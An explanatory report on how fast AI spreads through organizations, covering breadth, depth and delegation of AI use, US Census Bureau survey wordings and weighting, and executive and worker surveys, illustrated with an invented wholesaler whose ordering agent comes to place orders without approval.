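# How fast AI spreads through organizations and why the speed matters for risk

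## What it means for AI to spread through an organization

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across organizations and through the work inside them over time. Economists have studied it since at least the 1950s, when they looked at how hybrid seed corn spread, because an invention changes an economy only once many people use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent case. In late 2022, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which brought generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, to the general public. Firms of every kind have since adopted such tools.

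*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, cites an earlier review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to about 40 percent. Much of that gap arises because the surveys count different things. Measuring how fast AI is spreading therefore requires first deciding what to count. That choice also matters for risk, because a company whose staff ask a chatbot for advice and a company whose software commits money overnight both "use AI" but face very different risks.

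### One firm at four stages

Calder Fittings is an invented wholesaler of plumbing parts with 200 employees. Its first AI user is a purchasing clerk who polishes emails to suppliers with a free chatbot in a browser. Nobody told the clerk to use it, and the managers do not know. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) use the term "informal diffusion" for workers taking up tools that need no investment or permission from the employer. This is common, and in their 2024 survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, only about a third of AI users said that their employer had introduced the AI tool they mainly use.

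Some months later Calder's management buys a company licence. Such a licence usually provides a workspace that the firm administers centrally, with an account for each employee, separate from any personal accounts they hold. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies one such product, ChatGPT Enterprise, from the seller's side. Calder now has 200 accounts, and in an ordinary week 60 people open theirs.

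By the following year, several departments use the tool regularly. Sales staff draft quotes with it, the accounts office checks invoices against delivery notes, and purchasing compares price lists. About 120 people use it each week, many of them every day. A person still reads each result before anything is sent outside the company.

Then Calder connects an AI agent to its stock system. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task with many steps by itself, using other software. Calder's agent tracks stock levels, picks a supplier and prepares an order. For two months a clerk approves each order. After that, Calder lets the agent place any order below a set price without approval, and it places 900 of the month's 1,000 orders before anyone has looked at them. The purchasing clerks now have less reason to use the chatbot, and its weekly users fall to 117.

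| Stage | Employees using AI in a week | What they use it for | Orders placed without a person's approval | Does the firm use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 1 of 200 | A few emails | 0 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Company licence | 60 of 200 | Occasional questions and drafts | 0 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Several departments | 120 of 200 | Daily work in sales, accounts and purchasing | 0 of 1,000 | Yes |
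| Ordering agent | 117 of 200 | Daily work, mostly in sales and accounts | 900 of 1,000 | Yes |

"The firm uses AI" is true in every row. A yes-or-no question can detect only one event in this history, the clerk's first email, and it may miss even that because the manager who fills in the questionnaire has never heard of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper of the US Census Bureau, reports that workers in some firms use AI though the firm has not formally adopted it, and that some firms have adopted AI but their workers do not use it in their tasks.

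Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, attributes the problem to using the firm as the unit of analysis. A firm can have many AI applications, each with its own purpose and origin. Researchers also use "adopt", "use" and "invest in" almost interchangeably and rarely state which one their data record. Calder at the last stage has at least four applications, and only one of them spends money. Counting applications would be better, but most existing data describe firms or workers, so the practical remedy is to specify exactly which property of the firm or worker a number describes.

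### Breadth, depth and delegation

Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all. Calder became an AI-using firm on the first day the clerk used AI, and it counted as one firm however much its use grew after that. The share of its employees using AI rose from 0.5 percent to 60 percent, then fell slightly as the software took over the ordering.

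Depth, or the intensive margin, is how much people use AI where it has been adopted, including how many people use it, how often, and for how many tasks. Some numbers can measure either breadth or depth, depending on whether the unit is the worker or the firm. If 60 of a firm's 200 employees use AI, that figure measures breadth when counting workers and depth when counting firms, because it shows how far AI has spread within one firm. Breadth and depth can differ widely. Arntz and colleagues found that 64 percent of German employees used AI tools, but only 20 percent used them frequently.

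Depth is also the harder of the two to measure. Chatterji and colleagues use four measures, including messages per employee and messages per active user, and warn that no single one fully captures depth. Suppose Calder's 200 employees send 600 messages in a week. That is 3 messages per employee, whether 60 people sent them or only ten enthusiasts did. But messages per active user would be 10 in the first case and 60 in the second, where the other 190 employees worked as they always had.

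Delegation means handing a task to AI to complete without a person approving each step. Definitions in the research literature vary in breadth. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some basis for trust. The narrower definition is easier to measure because an observer can check whether somebody approved an order, while it is often unclear who is accountable for an order until one goes wrong.

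Deep use does not require delegation. At Calder's third stage, 120 people rely on AI all week but still approve everything it produces. Conversely, a warehouse can have a great deal of delegation and almost no breadth among its workers if one agent does the ordering and no employee uses a chatbot.

Delegation also does not follow directly from what the software can do. Calder's agent was the same program before and after a clerk stopped approving its orders. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades permission separately from capability, on five levels nicknamed from "hands on" to "mind off". At the lowest level, an agent performs a bounded task only when someone explicitly asks. At the third, people must approve the agent's actions, be able to undo them, or have some other way to limit the damage. At the fourth, the agent pursues a goal that people have set, within fixed limits,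 and nobody supervises the individual steps or can routinely reverse them. Calder moved from the third level to roughly the fourth by changing a setting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which covers supply chains, also treats the split of authority between people and agents as something a firm designs, so the same system can run with quite different degrees of human involvement.

For an organization, reversibility is how quickly and cheaply it could stop using AI or take back a task. Taking back the whole job of ordering is much harder than cancelling one bad order. If Calder has kept its purchasing clerks, it can switch the agent off right away, but if it has let them go, it must first hire and train replacements.

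The number of users is a poor measure of how far AI has spread through an organization. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring the use of agents also requires knowing what work people delegate and how much of it the system carries out. Its data come from Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes software and does other office work. Fewer than 1 percent of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, yet it produced 16.5 percent of the output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) on those accounts across Codex and ChatGPT. Tokens are an imperfect measure too, because placing a large order may take an agent fewer tokens than helping a clerk get a letter of complaint right.

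### Counting firms and counting employees

A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms using AI, with every firm counted equally. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, so large firms dominate the result.

If Calder were in a town with 19 other firms of five employees each, none of which used AI, the firm-weighted rate would be 5 percent and the employment-weighted rate 68 percent. The American economy is nearly as lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and 56.2 percent of employment. Whether those firms use AI therefore barely affects the firm-weighted rate but strongly affects the employment-weighted rate, which is how one Census Bureau survey could yield both 18 percent and 32 percent for the same winter. Neither rate measures how many people use AI. Once Calder counts as a user, the employment-weighted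 rate includes all 200 of its employees, even if only the clerk uses AI.

### The S-curve

Plotted against time, the use of a new technique tends to trace an S: a slow start, a fast middle, a slow approach to some final level. The classic evidence comes from American farms. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, state by state and district by district, and fitted to each series a logistic curve:

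p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, where adoption stops rising. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and the rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. With a ceiling of 80 percent, a rate of 1 per year and a midpoint in year 5, adoption is about 10 percent in year 3, 40 percent in year 5 and 70 percent in year 7. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gives a way to interpret the rate. At a rate of 1, adoption takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling, and at 0.5 it takes eight.

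Under the formula, adoption grows at each moment by r × p × (1 − p/K), in proportion to both the share that has already adopted and the room left under the ceiling. Growth is therefore slow at first, when there are few adopters to copy, and slow again near the end, when few holdouts remain. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) built a model of this kind for firms and tested it on twelve innovations in four industries. According to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021), the chance in this model that a remaining firm adopts next depends on how many others have adopted, how profitable the innovation is, and how large an investment it requires. The time it took for half the firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

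Griliches plotted acreage, which reflects how much of the work had changed over, while Mansfield plotted breadth, the percentage of larger firms that had adopted at all. The two curves can be years apart. Almost no corn farmers planted all their land with hybrid seed at first. They tried it on a small part, watched the yield and then planted more, so the curve for farmers who had tried the seed ran well ahead of the curve for acres. Calder behaved the same way. The curve for AI's breadth could therefore be close to its ceiling while the curve for delegation has barely started to rise.

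Estimates of the ceiling should be trusted less than they usually are, because early data hardly constrain them. The curve above levels off at 80 percent. A curve with the same rate but a midpoint about eight months earlier would level off at half that height if its ceiling were 40 percent. In year 2 the two curves are at 3.8 and 3.6 percent, a difference that no ordinary survey could detect. Ceilings also change over time. Griliches expected them to rise as breeders produced better hybrids, and the models behind AI tools have been improving much faster than seed corn did.

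The formula also describes adoption without explaining it. Griliches later described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises as time passes but the curve doesn't include the causes. For corn, the cause was largely profit. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so farmers on good land gained the most bushels and switched fastest. Seed breeders also had to develop separate hybrids for each region, which delayed the start of adoption in the South by about a decade.

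Adapting AI to a firm's own work is the counterpart to that local breeding. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that its competitors can also buy, and made it valuable by applying it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Such work takes time in every firm, but starting to use AI takes hardly any. All but one of Mansfield's innovations required heavy new equipment, whereas Calder's clerk needed only a browser. If investment costs slow diffusion, as Mansfield found, r should be high for the breadth of AI and lower for uses that a firm has to build into its own systems, including delegation.

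### Speed and control

Speed matters for control because institutions need time to notice and correct mistakes, and they can come to depend on AI before they have done so. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, that people know too little about a technology's harms to control it well early on, and groups with a stake in the technology obstruct control later. An auditor who visits Calder once a year may find a fault in the agent's ordering only after it has placed some 10,000 orders and the clerks who could have taken over have left. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends this worry to a whole society, holding that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

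## The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses

Regular counts of who uses AI are needed to judge whether it is spreading faster than the institutions around it can adapt. The largest such count is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which grew out of a survey of small businesses early in the Covid pandemic. The BTOS has included a question about AI since September 2023, and the Bureau publishes new results every two weeks.

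### How the survey works

The sample consists of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels of roughly 200,000. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), each panel reports every 12 weeks for a year, and the form takes about nine minutes to fill in. The panels take turns, so entirely different firms answer any two successive surveys, and small changes between those surveys mean little. In the Bureau's figures, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists by survey, reported AI use fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February 2026, but it is unlikely that 7 percent of the firms using AI stopped within two weeks.

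The survey covers businesses outside farming that have at least one employee and receipts of $1,000 or more. It leaves out people who work for themselves without staff, a group that may be growing. In *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), an interview published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the economist John Haltiwanger describes a dramatic rise in new businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone. Haltiwanger advises the Bureau on its AI questions. His working hypothesis is that AI now does support work for which founders once needed employees. If so, the survey leaves out some of the heaviest users of AI in the economy.

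About one firm in ten responds. During 12 weeks in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added extra questions about AI, about 117,000 businesses answered, or roughly 20,000 per survey. By comparison, the best-known American surveys of executives have 1,000 respondents or fewer. If 20 percent of firms use AI, an estimate from 20,000 randomly chosen firms would have a margin of sampling error of only about half a percentage point.

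The nine in ten firms that do not respond are a bigger worry. If 25 percent of the firms that respond use AI, but only 15 percent of the others do, the true rate is 16 percent, and repeating the survey with the same flaw would not reveal this. The survey could also understate AI use, if the heaviest users are the least likely to fill in government forms. As long as the kinds of firms that respond stay much the same, nonresponse distorts the level more than the trend, so the survey is better evidence that use is rising than of how many firms use AI.

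One person also answers for the whole firm and may not know whether it uses AI. Allen notes that about 10 to 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know" in the last four surveys of 2025. The Bureau keeps those firms in the total when it calculates the share that use AI, so any that do use it lower the published rate.

### Three wordings

The Bureau has changed the question twice, and each change starts a new series.

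| Wording | First collected | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in "producing goods or services" | September 2023 | 3.7% | About 10% (September 2025) |
| AI in "any of its business functions" | November 2025 | 17.3% | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% (November 1, 2026) |

All three versions ask about the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau deliberately made the first version narrow, framing it around production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. Calder Fittings, the invented wholesaler, could have truthfully answered "no" while its clerk used AI to polish messages to suppliers.

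When the Bureau widened the question in November 2025, the national rate went from about 10 to 17.3 percent within about two months. Almost none of that increase came from growth in AI use. By Allen's figures, the rate under the old wording had risen 3.9 points over the year to September, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point.

The jump also varied by industry. The rate rose 10.6 percentage points in professional services, which include law and accounting firms, to about 33 percent. In manufacturing it rose 7.5 points, more than doubling from roughly 5 to 12 percent. The larger proportional rise in manufacturing makes sense because a law firm's product consists largely of documents, so AI that drafts them counts as production under either wording, while a factory that uses AI just to write advertisements counts only under the broader one. Even under the broader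 wording, most firms did not use AI. In the information sector, which has the highest rate of all, more than six in ten businesses still did not use it for anything, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank.

Over the following 11 months, the rate rose to 24.6 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use increased among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026 but did not change significantly among smaller firms. Smaller firms followed over the summer, with use among those with one to four employees rising from less than 20 percent in the spring to an average of 23.3 percent by October.

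The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months, and the answers have been good forecasts so far. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22 percent expected to be using it, and in late July 21.8 percent were. Firms' forecasts in early 2025 were about as accurate. This is some evidence that the people filling in the form know what their firms are doing.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". To comply with Executive Order 14434, the Bureau adopted its third wording, and since October 19 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". People in the industry mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect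 that surpasses human abilities, so a manager whose staff draft letters with a chatbot might reasonably hesitate to say the business uses it.

The first two results under the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, against 24.6 percent in the last survey under the old one. Because each panel is surveyed again after 12 weeks, the best comparison is with the result 12 weeks earlier. The two new results are up 2.4 and 2.6 points from then, within the range of 12-week rises in the five surveys before the change (1.8 to 3.2 points). The renaming therefore had no visible effect on the share of firms that say they use AI.

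The new name may have affected the share of firms that do not know whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts that share at 13.9 percent after the change, but adds that nobody has established a link. The timing is consistent with one. Just before the change, only 9.4 percent of health care firms had given neither a "yes" nor a "no", and health care is the one sector for which Kent Applied gives both shares. If "yes" answers stayed on trend while "do not know" rose, most of the newly unsure firms would probably have said "no" otherwise.

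The Bureau changed the question's list of examples as well as the name. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the versions in full in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The earlier list named technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, and the new one names uses such as forecasting, pricing and coding. Clearer examples could have led some firms to recognize themselves as users while the odd name put off others, leaving the total unchanged. Software makers have also been adding AI to ordinary office programs, which gives managers a better reason to be unsure than a change of name does. The Bureau could have separated these causes by sending each wording to a random half of a panel, but it switched every firm at once. A weaker test will come in January 2027, when firms start to see the new term for the second time. If the name is the problem, the "do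 not know" share should fall as they get used to it.

For now, the level of AI use is less certain than before. About 25 percent of respondents say "yes" and nearly 14 percent are unsure, so the true share of users among respondents could be from 25 to 39 percent.

### The dip of 2025

In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI fell from a peak of around 14 percent in July to about 12 percent by the end of August.

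That line is based on few large firms. By Allen's count, they supplied 2.2 percent of responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. With a sample that small, a true rate of 13 percent can easily come out as 10 or 16. Averaging six surveys, as Willison does in an updated version of the chart, narrows the range to a little over a point either way. A two-point fall in such an average is therefore at the edge of what chance would produce, and there is reason to suspect a real decline. Allen also found that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, nationally and in most of the five large industries he examined, though not in finance.

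Nobody can extend Apollo's line, because the Bureau dropped the question two months later. Under the broader wording, the average for the same group of large firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Adoption had a slower quarter in the summer of 2025, but a lasting decline is hard to reconcile with a rise of ten points the following year.

### The same answers, counted two ways

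Willison's updated chart gives average rates for seven size groups over the six surveys to early October 2026. The four smallest groups, which cover firms with 1 to 49 employees, average 22.6 percent. Allen's note gives the share of American firms and of employment in each size class. Weighting the rates by each set of shares produces the two national figures.

| Employees | Share using AI | Share of all firms | Points added to the firm-weighted rate | Share of employment | Points added to the employment-weighted rate |
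|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95.0% | 21.5 | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.4 | 56.2% | 22.9 |
| All firms | | 100% | About 23 | 100% | About 34 |

So about 23 percent of firms use AI, and about 34 percent of employees work at a firm that does. The first figure is close to the Bureau's published national rate, which averaged 23.3 percent over the same six surveys. The two differ slightly, partly because a plain average of the four smallest groups gives too little weight to firms with fewer than five employees, which are more than half of American firms.

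The two rates can also change by very different amounts. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted AI tomorrow and no other firm did, the firm-weighted rate would rise by half a point, which would be hard to tell from noise, while the employment-weighted rate would rise by 33 points, to about 68 percent. If instead the rate among firms with fewer than 50 employees rose by ten points, the firm-weighted rate would rise by 9.5 points and the employment-weighted rate by less than three. The employment-weighted rate is the better guide to how much of the economy could come to depend on AI, but the national rate that the Bureau publishes every two weeks is firm-weighted.

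A firm's industry matters as much as its size. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26. In May the rate in retail was about 14 percent. Haltiwanger lists restaurants, hotels, transport and warehousing as other industries where AI was rare.

### What adopters use AI for

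The regular question measures the breadth of AI use. To learn about its depth, the Bureau added a longer set of questions to the survey from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. It had run a first supplement two years earlier. The new supplement asked about 15 business functions, the tasks for which workers use AI, and effects on the organization and employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by economists at the Bureau and the University of Maryland, analyses the answers.

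Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in only three business functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Calder's ordering agent works in sourcing, so the kind of use in which software commits a firm's money was still uncommon.

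The pattern for workers' tasks was similar. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported using it for writing or editing, about half for searching for information, and nearly half for analysing documents. Only 13 percent reported coding, according to the economist Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In 65 percent of cases, workers used it for three tasks or fewer.

Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms must therefore have had workers who used AI even though the firm reported no use in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41 and 32 percent. Haltiwanger had expected a larger gap, and interprets the small one to mean that firms know some workers use AI for tasks such as email without being required to. But the firm's respondent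 answered both questions, so both figures omit any use that managers have not noticed, which weakens this interpretation.

Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, 15 percent had trained existing staff, 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. A firm that changed nothing to start using AI can probably stop without much trouble.

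### Replaced tasks and lost jobs

Most firms reported that AI helped people with work they still did, which usage studies call augmentation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share that used AI only in this way at 66 percent. Another 25 percent combined augmentation with replacing tasks, creating new ones, or both. Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau said in a talk to statisticians that about one in four had used AI to replace any tasks.

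Tabarrok's figures from the same supplement look much lower. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it enhanced work an employee already did, 10 percent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it introduced a new task. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of percentages have different bases. If the higher percentages cover only firms that reported some effect on tasks, and Tabarrok's cover all firms using AI, the two sets roughly agree, and about half of the firms using AI had noticed no effect on tasks.

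AI was replacing employees in more tasks, though from a low starting point. Among firms where AI had taken over some tasks, the share that called the number of tasks "large" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent between the two supplements, and the share that called it "moderate" rose from 13 to 22 percent. The remaining 71 percent in the later supplement called it small. Combined with Tabarrok's other figures, this means that AI had taken over a large number of employees' tasks in roughly one American firm in 800. Even these firms had not necessarily delegated the tasks to AI, since a person may still approve the results.

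Job losses were even rarer. Two percent of firms said that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said that AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, when only about 5 percent of firms used AI, the shares were 2.6 and 2.8 percent. AI use spread considerably over those two years, but the share of firms cutting jobs because of it did not rise. Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that the 2 percent figure also holds for large firms, so it does not just reflect the many tiny businesses with nobody to dismiss.

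These answers are limited evidence about jobs. They show how many firms cut staff, but not how many people each one let go. A manager who decides not to replace a retiree may well answer "no change". The supplement also closed in February 2026, and the national adoption rate has risen by about a third since then. Haltiwanger himself is "very cautious" about the result for that last reason, and thinks job losses could accelerate.

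*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* relates changes in a firm's employment to the number of functions in which it uses AI, its operational investment in AI, and the extent to which its workers use AI in their tasks. Firms that used AI in more functions, and firms that invested more, were more likely to report falling employment. Workers' own use of AI had no significant link to cuts once the analysis accounted for those two factors. Haltiwanger says the firms cutting jobs tended to be those making big organizational changes. In the same data, firms with broader use of AI also reported better commercial performance, so the cuts do not look like a simple sign of distress.

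The correlation does not establish that broad use of AI causes job losses. A company that is already reorganizing to save money may buy AI and cut staff as part of the same plan. Managers who have spent heavily on AI may also be quicker to credit it with cuts they would have made anyway. Jarmin warns that causal effects are hard to extract from surveys like this. Still, these firms matter most for reversibility because they have built AI into many functions and have fewer staff left to take the work back.

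## Surveys of executives and of workers

Three American surveys gave very different figures for AI use at the end of 2025. In the BTOS, 18 percent of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of working-age adults run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions about 1,000 senior executives a month for its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Their answers indicated that 54 percent of the workforce had an employer that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 78 percent had one that used AI of some kind.

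Allen compares the four figures and considers the possible reasons for the gap. All four can be right if the gap is mostly due to differences in what each survey counts, but some are wrong if it is mostly due to what respondents know or are willing to admit.

### From 18 to 78 percent

Allen thinks firm size is probably the most important reason for the gap between 18 and 78 percent, since only the executives' figures are employment-weighted. But weighting the BTOS by employment raises its rate only to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

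The mix of firms in the Atlanta Fed's sample does not explain the rest of the gap with the BTOS. Firms with 250 or more employees made up 27.4 percent of the sample, far above their share of American firms. Before weighting, 69.4 percent of the sample used AI. Even if all the large firms used it, at least 58 percent of the smaller ones must have too, compared with about 18 percent of firms that size in the BTOS.

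The wording of the questions matters more. The BTOS asks one general question about use in the past two weeks, while the executives tick the categories their firm uses from a list of seven, including data processing with machine learning, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory manager may not think of a robot arm as AI until he sees robotics on the list. If only language models count, the executives' figure drops from 78 to 54 percent. Asking about investment instead of use gives yet another result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI.

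The BTOS supplement is another example, with an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for business functions but 41 percent for workers' tasks. Putting these figures in order gives a rough breakdown of the whole gap.

| What the figure counts | Percent | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: firms using AI in a business function | 18 | |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32 | 14 |
| BTOS: firms whose workers use AI for tasks, weighted by employment | 41 | 9 |
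| Executives: firms using language models, weighted by employment | 54 | 13 |
| Executives: firms using any of the seven categories, weighted by employment | 78 | 24 |

The 13-point gap in the fourth row is the most interesting, because both figures use the same weighting and cover similar technology, so the main difference is who answered.

BTOS respondents may know less about their firms' AI use than senior executives do. If every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 used AI, the national rate would have been about 29 percent instead of 18. Some respondents who answered "no" may also have been mistaken.

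A good deal of AI use by employees is probably hidden from whoever fills in the Census Bureau's BTOS form. According to the BTOS, firms whose workers used AI for their tasks employed 41 percent of the workforce. According to the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. Unlike the worker survey, the BTOS leaves out government staff and the self-employed, but those groups would need to use AI far more than everyone else to reconcile the two figures.

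Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much, because executives report such high rates. Those rates are a good reason to think that executives know about their workers' use, but they are little evidence of what BTOS respondents know. Even the executives may not know about all of it. If all of the 41 percent worked at firms that used language models, three quarters of the employees at those firms would have to be users. That share is high for a technology that most workers in most occupations had not taken up.

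The effect of pressure to give the approved answer is harder to measure. Soon after ChatGPT came out, firms worried about security, and employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel the opposite pressure, to show that they are using AI to become more efficient. This could inflate both of the executives' figures. But about nine in ten of the same executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, which would be an odd answer from people trying to appear more efficient. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare executives' answers with records of actual use at the same firms.

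### A sample of large organizations

The consultancy McKinsey reports an even higher figure. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89 percent of respondents worked at organizations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36 percent of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights respondents' answers by their country's share of world GDP, but this does not correct for their organizations' size.

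*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's result with the BTOS rate for early May, 19.8 percent. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the BTOS rate had reached 40.7 percent by October. Surveying only large firms could therefore double the rate, but it would still be far below McKinsey's 89 percent.

Much of the remainder probably comes from who chose to respond. At least 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents, or 87 percent, used AI in their own work, about twice the share among American workers that spring. Seniority is part of the reason, since 654 of those 1,490 held top executive posts, and about 80 percent of chief executives in the Real-Time Population Survey use generative AI. People who use AI are probably also more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

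The share of respondents whose organizations use AI is already so high that it has little room to grow, and it rose by just one point in a year. Measures of how extensively organizations use AI showed more change. The share of respondents whose organizations used AI in three or more functions rose from 51 to 56 percent. At organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share "scaling" AI agents, McKinsey's term for use beyond experiments and pilots, rose from 27 to 40 percent, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22 percent. The scaling figure is the closest these surveys come to measuring delegation, but it is only a rough measure because an agent in wide use may still wait for a person to approve each step.

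### What executives see and expect

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia run surveys similar to the Atlanta Fed's. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of firms used AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. The American figure is the employment-weighted one in Allen's note, so it overstates the share of American firms that use AI, although Yotzov and colleagues describe all these figures as shares of firms.

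The respondents in the American and British surveys are who they claim to be, because staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their position and pay them nothing. Paid online surveys aimed at a narrow group such as executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate make up as much as 80 percent of respondents.

Most of the executives used AI themselves, but not much. In a typical week, 28 percent did not use it at all, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours. The executives averaged 1.5 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for American employees who answered the same question.

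Of the four countries, only Britain has an earlier round of the same questions. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week, a proportional increase about three times as large. Because the panel and the wording stayed the same, these changes are better evidence of speed than the level of use in any country.

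More than 90 percent of executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no change in productivity. But the answer options were coarse. The smallest effect executives could choose was "less than 5 percent", which the researchers counted as 2.5 percent, so an executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact".

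Executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. *Firm Data on AI* translates that cut into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions and predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. The gap is wider when these workers are compared only with American executives, which is fairer. Those executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3 percent and employment to fall by 1.2 percent.

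It is hard to know which group to believe. Executives decide whom to hire, and in these panels their one-year forecasts of sales and employment have been close to what happened. Their forecasts about AI seem less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Employees, however, may not notice when their employer cuts jobs by hiring fewer people. A group of British executives who expected job losses thought that about two thirds of the reduction would happen this way.

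Executives do not expect many more firms to start using AI. In a newer round of the survey, from May to July 2026 in seven countries, only 4 percent of firms on net expected to move from no AI to some within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* If they are right, the share of firms that executives report using AI is close to its limit, and most further diffusion will have to come from firms using AI more. But firms in most of those countries also forecast a fall in their use of generative AI, which would break sharply with the trend so far and is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these forecasts.

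### Daily and occasional use

The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers about themselves, so its results don't depend on how well informed their managers are. Each quarter about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer it through a commercial online panel, for less than three dollars each. They are not a random sample, so the researchers set targets for age, education, income and other traits, and weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey.

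People who join online panels may still be keener on AI than others. The best evidence against a large bias is that the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with one from a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access. Workers may also not notice AI inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, which would make the estimates too low, so Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, treat theirs as a lower bound.

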